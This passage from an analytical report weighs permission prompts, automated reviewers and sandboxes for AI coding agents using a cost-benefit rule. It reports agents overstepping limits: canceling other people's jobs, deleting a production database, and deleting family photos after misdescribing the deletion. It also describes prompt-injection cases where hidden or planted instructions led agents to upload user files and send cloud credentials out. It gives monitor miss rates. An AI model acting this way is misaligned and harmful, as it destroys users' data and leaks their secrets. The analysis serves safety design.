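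Stating the rules also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 reruns with the rules in the request, no agent proposed an overreaching action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25 to 94 percent for Claude Code, from 34 to 99 percent for Codex, and from 21 to 49 percent for Qwen Code. The paired tests by Qu and colleagues, with and without a statement of consent, are consistent with this. Clear instructions may prevent more harm than any reviewer, because the agent doesn't propose the overreaching action.

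Some errors remained even with clear rules. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but allowed 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. Anthropic hides the results of tool calls from Claude Code's reviewer to protect it from hostile text, but this also makes it harder for the reviewer to enforce rules about ownership. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier result. In a test of several models, reviewers that knew the rules missed 60 percent of unauthorised cancellations without such results and 4 percent with them.

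These are best-case results for stated rules, because the researchers took the rules from the answer key. Real users would have to think of every important limit in advance and word it correctly. Writing rules didn't help the participants in Ting Yan's experiment, although most of their rules only told the assistant to ask.

### Reconciling the high and low detection rates

Claude Code's reviewer blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands in the tester study and as few as a third of overreaching actions in another. The results are compatible because the danger in the tester study was clear from the commands themselves, while overreach can depend on context. Cancelling a job, for example, is routine, and becomes overreach only if the job belongs to someone else and the user didn't want other people's jobs touched.

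Anthropic's 52 real cases fall in between. The reviewer caught 83 percent of them, and most of the misses that were examined happened because it misjudged consent. Real work presumably includes both kinds of action, but nobody has published the proportions, so the reviewer's overall detection rate in everyday use is unknown.

Nobody appears to have given the ambiguous tasks to people either. Permission prompts are most likely to beat a model on these tasks, because users know what they meant. But a user who sees a request to cancel `job-dev-4819-x` still has to recognise that the job isn't theirs. If the prompt shows only the identifier, they may be no better able to tell than the reviewer.

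A rough calculation shows when users would stop more dangerous actions than the reviewer. Suppose users refuse 13.6 percent of obviously dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and the reviewer blocks 89 percent. Suppose the reviewer also blocks 46 percent of actions that break an unstated limit, its rate during the November tasks. Users who refused every action of this second kind would stop more dangerous actions overall only if obvious dangers made up less than about 42 percent of the total. If they refused 60 percent, as Yan's participants did with overreach, obvious dangers would have to make up less than about 16 percent.

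So the reviewer is probably an improvement for someone who clicks through prompts the way the testers did. But a careful user who refused 95 percent of both kinds of dangerous action would do better than the reviewer, whatever the mix of the two. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still recommended that people review changes to such infrastructure themselves. With auto mode as the default, careful users have to know about this advice and switch back to manual approval.

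### What a sandbox can and can't stop

A sandbox can block a dangerous action even if nobody recognises the danger. If a command tries to change a file outside the permitted folders, the operating system blocks the change, whether the cause is an attacker, a misunderstanding or an overeager agent. The limits also apply to any program that the command starts, so they cover a harmful script with a harmless name. Once an automated reviewer approves a command, it doesn't limit what the command can reach, as Giri and Raina point out about Kiro's reviewer.

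Sandboxes also reduce interruptions. Anthropic measured 84 percent fewer permission prompts in its internal use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) reports that agents in the code editor Cursor stop 40 percent less often with a sandbox than without one, and that a third of requests on supported platforms run in the sandbox. The most common reason sandboxed agents in Cursor ask for permission is to reach the internet. The 84 and 40 percent figures come from different products and count different things. Neither measures harm, and even a sandbox that allowed everything would eliminate prompts.

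A sandbox doesn't block harmful actions that its rules allow. An agent can still delete a week of unsaved work in a project it is allowed to edit, or send data to a server it is allowed to contact. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in which hidden instructions in a file led Claude Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on its approved list. Anthropic has since restricted which accounts Cowork can use, but any approved service that accepts uploads could create a similar risk.

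Sandboxing also has gaps in coverage. According to Anthropic's sandboxing guide, Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start, but not to the agent's own file-editing tools. By default, sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including files they can't change. If the sandbox fails to start, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting. Anthropic also describes stronger setups that isolate all of Claude Code, but these can't protect a project folder that the agent needs to edit.

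Commands that don't work inside the sandbox bring back the original problem. The agent can ask to run them outside it, and then a user or an automated reviewer has to decide. A user who approves every such request gains little from the sandbox. Someone who works in a sandbox all day may also allow more and more network addresses until it blocks almost nothing important.

Even so, a sandbox can stop attacks that a reviewer has little chance of catching. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that included instructions to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so a reviewer that checks actions against the user's wishes would have found nothing unusual. Limits on file access and network traffic would have blocked the theft no matter who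 asked for it.

Anthropic therefore describes auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. The two have different weaknesses, as Grigorev's lost database illustrates. Terraform needs access to the cloud provider to create anything, so a sandbox that allowed this access would also have let it delete the database. Claude Code's current reviewer is supposed to block the deletion command by default, although Grigorev had accepted the agent's proposal and might also have explicitly approved the command.

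A stricter boundary would probably have protected the family photos that Cowork deleted better than another check on the request. The agent had misdescribed what it was going to delete, so a reviewer relying on that description could have made the same mistake as Nick Davidov. Cowork can let an agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them. Under that setting, the agent could have sorted the photos but not deleted them, even with Davidov's approval.

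## When is a prompt worth the interruption?

A permission prompt is worth showing if the harm it prevents costs more, on average, than the interruption. For a given kind of request, let p be the base rate of dangerous requests and L the average loss when a dangerous action goes ahead. Without a prompt, the expected loss per request is p × L. With a prompt, users refuse a share d of the dangerous requests, which prevents a loss of p × d × L. In exchange, every request costs c to answer, and users refuse a share f of the harmless requests, at an average cost of r each. Leaving deterrence aside, the prompt is worth keeping if:

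p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × r

The rule doesn't include the approval rate. A rate of 97 percent limits how large f and p × d can be, but it doesn't measure L, which often determines whether a prompt is worth the interruption. The value of r is usually positive, because the agent has to find another way to do something harmless, but it can be negative, as when a developer refuses a pointless edit and saves the time it would have taken to undo.

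*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) applied the same reasoning to security advice, such as telling people to check web addresses for signs of fraud. Herley argued that advice does more harm than good unless the burden of following it is smaller than the reduction in risk multiplied by the harm. If an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim spends ten hours recovering, even advice that prevented every attack would justify only about one second of each user's time per day.

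### Three kinds of request

The base rates and losses in the table below are assumptions, as is the $0.25 cost of answering a prompt (ten seconds of a developer's time at $90 an hour). The 13.6 percent detection rate comes from Anthropic's study of paid testers, and 5 percent is roughly the rate among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The calculation ignores the cost of refusing harmless requests.

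| Request | Base rate (p) | Loss (L) | Loss prevented per prompt, d = 13.6% | Loss prevented per prompt, d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 0.001% | $100 | $0.0001 | $0.00005 |
| Run a general command | 0.1% | $2,000 | $0.27 | $0.10 |
| Delete production data | 1% | $50,000 | $68 | $25 |

The permission prompt for reading a file costs about 1,800 times as much as it saves. Closer attention wouldn't make the prompt worthwhile, because even a user who caught every dangerous read would save only a tenth of a cent per prompt.

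The prompt for a general command roughly breaks even, so whether it is worth showing depends on how attentive the user is. At a detection rate of 5 percent, it prevents ten cents of loss but takes 25 cents of the user's time. Refusals of harmless commands could also make it not worth showing. If users refuse 3 percent of harmless commands and each refusal wastes two minutes, the prompt costs another nine cents.

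Asking before a production deletion is clearly worthwhile, even if the user is tired. The prompt would still be worth the interruption if users caught only one dangerous deletion in 2,000.

If users refused 3 percent of harmless requests in each case, all three prompts would have an approval rate of about 97 percent. But the prompt for a production deletion prevents 500,000 times as much loss as the prompt for reading a file.

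*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simpler rule, that irreversible actions always need approval and reading files generally doesn't. This agrees with the calculation in the two extreme cases. In the sample where Anthropic judged 0.8 percent of tool calls irreversible, the rule would produce eight prompts per 1,000 calls. At 25 cents per prompt, those would cost $2, compared with about $40 for Kiro's 158 prompts per 1,000 calls. But the rule ignores the size of the loss. It would require approval for permanently deleting a temporary file, which rarely matters, but generally not for reading a file of passwords, which can be the first step in a theft.

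### What does an interruption cost?

Ten seconds is a plausible time for reading and answering a short prompt. Participants who answered every prompt in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* took about eight seconds per prompt. Hossain and colleagues measured a median of 16.3 seconds for a short description and 33.2 seconds for a prompt that stated the action's consequence. At the same hourly rate, those times cost $0.41 and $0.83.

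A slower prompt can still be the better one. At the detection rates from that experiment, 45 percent for the short prompt and 76 percent for the longer one, the short prompt for a general command would save $0.49 after the cost of answering, and the longer one would save $0.69. The longer prompt also led people to refuse more harmless requests, which would cancel its advantage if each such refusal cost more than about $3.30. Both savings are probably too high, because the experiment was much easier than ordinary work.

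A permission prompt takes time to read, but it also interrupts the user and delays the task. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention, and counts the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay separately. Its agents ask for missing information, but permission prompts can be counted the same way. If an hour's delay costs the user $6, a ten-minute wait for an answer adds $1 to the cost of the prompt, and asking before a general command no longer saves more than it costs. The delay costs less if the agent has other work to do while it waits.

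A prompt can also make users less attentive to the next one. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* describes every unnecessary request as a burden on everything else that needs the user's attention. Suppose an agent asks to read 50 files and then to delete production data. If the file prompts lower the user's detection rate from 17 to 5 percent, as the tester study might suggest, the deletion prompt prevents $60 less in losses. Spread over the 50 file prompts, that adds $1.20 to the cost of each, nearly five times the cost of answering it.

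In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 requests, using 125 deliberately difficult actions. When the reviewer had to decide every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones went ahead. The lowest share, 42 percent, came from sending the reviewer only 64 percent of the actions. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the simulation shows that asking about every action can be less safe, but doesn't establish that it is less safe for real users.

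However, skipping too many reviews can let errors compound. In a model from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the harm from an unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that nobody reviews. In one example, the expected harm per action starts at a third of the burden of a review. No action would merit a review if judged on its own, but the best policy in the model is to review about a fifth of them. In the model, reviewed actions do no harm, so the case for these extra reviews would be weaker with users who miss most of the dangerous requests.

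### Asking a person after an automated review

If an automated reviewer already checks each action, a prompt helps only when the user catches something the reviewer missed. In the tester study, people refused 6 of 1,053 dangerous commands that the reviewer had allowed, an additional detection rate of about 0.6 percent. Using this rate for d reduces the loss prevented to about one cent for a general command, far below the cost of asking.

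For a production deletion, the prompt prevents an additional $2.85 in losses, still more than 11 times its cost. Under these assumptions, a second check by an inattentive person is worthwhile when enough is at stake. This fits Anthropic's advice to review such changes by hand.

A person's review may add far more protection when the danger depends on a limit that the user never stated. In the November tests of such cases, Claude Code's reviewer allowed 54 percent of overreaching actions. If users refused 60 percent of the actions it missed, they would catch another 32 percent of all overreaching actions, and a prompt for a general command would prevent $0.65 of loss. If they refused only 13.6 percent, the prompt would prevent $0.15, which is less than the interruption costs.

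### Adding deterrence

The rule so far assumes that the base rate stays the same when the prompt disappears. Suppose that it is p₀ with the prompt and p₁ without it. The expected loss is then p₁ × L without the prompt and p₀ × (1 − d) × L with it. Before subtracting the costs of asking, the benefit of the prompt is:

(p₁ − p₀ × (1 − d)) × L

If nobody reads the prompt, d is zero and the benefit is (p₁ − p₀) × L. This is positive whenever removing the prompt would make dangerous requests more common.

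A small deterrent effect could make a prompt worth keeping for a general command. If a tired user catches 5 percent of dangerous requests, the prompt prevents an expected loss of only ten cents, which is less than the cost of answering it. But if removing the prompt raised the rate of dangerous requests from 0.1 to 0.11 percent, keeping it would save 30 cents, slightly more than that cost.

There is little evidence that prompts deter coding agents. If prompts instead lead users to write more careless instructions, p₁ could be lower than p₀, and the prompt would be worth less than the basic rule implies. If an automated reviewer deters requests as well as a prompt does, p₁ equals p₀ and the prompt has no extra benefit from deterrence.

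### Firefox's notification prompts

The argument from high approval rates amounts to replacing a question with its usual answer. Mozilla did this in 2019 with one of the most common prompts on the web, which asks whether a site may send desktop notifications. According to Mozilla's *Reducing Notification Permission Prompt Spam in Firefox*, sites were increasingly asking out of context and without any request from the user.

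Mozilla later reported that Firefox showed 1.45 billion notification permission prompts in one month, and users accepted 23.66 million of them, or 1.6 percent. They clicked "Not Now" about 500 million times. If each click took two seconds, users spent roughly 280,000 hours that month declining notifications.

Starting with version 72, Firefox showed the full notification prompt only after the user had clicked, tapped or pressed a key on the site. Without that interaction, it showed a small icon in the address bar, which the user could click to allow notifications.

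A version of the decision rule supports this change. Herley values users' time at $14.50 an hour, twice the US minimum wage, so a two-second prompt costs a little under a cent. If every prompt took two seconds and 1.6 percent of users wanted notifications, asking everyone would be worthwhile only if the prompt was worth about 50 cents to each person who said yes. That seems unlikely when those people could get the same result from the icon.

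With coding agents, unlike in the Firefox case, the usual answer is yes. A wrong automatic answer in Firefox makes someone miss notifications until they click an icon, whereas wrongly approving an agent's request may delete a database. In the production case above, automatic approval would be right 99 times out of 100 but still cause an average loss of $500 per request. A prompt with a detection rate of 13.6 percent would reduce that loss only to $432, so it would be worth showing, but most of the risk would remain.

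A closer match to Firefox's approach is to block risky actions by default and let the user lift the block, as Claude Code's reviewer does with `terraform destroy`. A mistaken block delays the work until the user lifts it. But blocking every action by default would stop the agent from doing almost anything.

Mozilla also kept the prompts whose answers it couldn't predict. When a prompt followed a click or other action by the user, existing users accepted 24 percent of first requests and new users accepted 56 percent. In *Default to "Never Allow" for notification permission prompt denials*, johannh explained that users of Firefox's test version accepted 52 percent of a site's first prompts, but only 14 percent of prompts that followed one refusal or ignored request. Mozilla therefore replaced "Not Now" with "Never" in the prompt from Firefox 70.

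Asking only when the user's answer is uncertain makes sense for notifications because a wrong guess does little harm either way. A vendor that applied this policy to agents would stop asking about production deletions if users approved 99 percent of them. With the losses assumed here, it should stop asking only if fewer than about one deletion in 27,000 was dangerous.

### What if the base rate and the loss are guesses?

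Nobody has published p or L for the requests that coding agents make, so a critic can fairly object that the rule turns guesses into precise-looking dollar amounts. If the assumed base rate for a general command could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the prompt could prevent anywhere from 3 cents to $2.72 of loss. Vendors that want to remove prompts and people who want to keep them could each choose the figure that supports their position.

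Even the meaning of "dangerous" is open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions three times, each time in the role of a different reviewer. It labeled 30 percent of the actions as needing some control when it played a pragmatic reviewer, and 64 percent when it played a cautious one.

Herley found a similar lack of data about attacks on ordinary users, and observed that security experts tend to assume the worst case when they lack data. If an attack harms one user in 1,000, using the harm to a victim instead of the average harm per user exaggerates the benefit of a precaution 1,000 times. L should likewise be the average loss from a dangerous action, not the worst imaginable one. Grigorev and PocketOS both got their databases back, so L for a typical production deletion should not assume that the company collapses.

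Better estimates are possible but take time. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from an agent's accuracy on benchmarks and updating the estimate after each success or failure. This works well for common mistakes but less well for rare ones, because 1,000 harmless requests in a row would still be consistent with a base rate of 0.3 percent, three times the figure assumed for a general command. Vendors could pool data from many users, but someone would have to identify the dangerous requests that users approved.

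Rough estimates are enough to settle some cases. A prompt to read an ordinary file would be worth the interruption only if p × L were about 1,800 times larger, and a prompt before a production deletion would stop being worth it only if p × L were about 270 times smaller. The accuracy of the guesses matters most for general commands, where reasonable people can disagree about whether to ask.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz pointed out that anyone who directly sets a threshold for when software should ask or act is making an implicit assumption about costs and benefits. The paper describes LookOut, an email assistant that chose between opening the user's calendar, asking first and doing nothing. LookOut compared the expected value of each choice, but users could also set the levels of confidence at which it would ask or act. Similarly, with the figures used here,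 a vendor that removes a prompt is assuming that p × L is less than $1.84, whether or not it has done the calculation.

Another option is to exclude some actions from the calculation. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) combines expected benefits with limits on severe risk, and doesn't let an agent take an external action when its authorisation is unknown, though the agent may still ask for permission. A vendor could use such a limit to require approval for every production deletion without estimating how often one is dangerous. The vendor would still have to decide which losses are severe, and the prompt would give little protection to a user who approved it without checking it.
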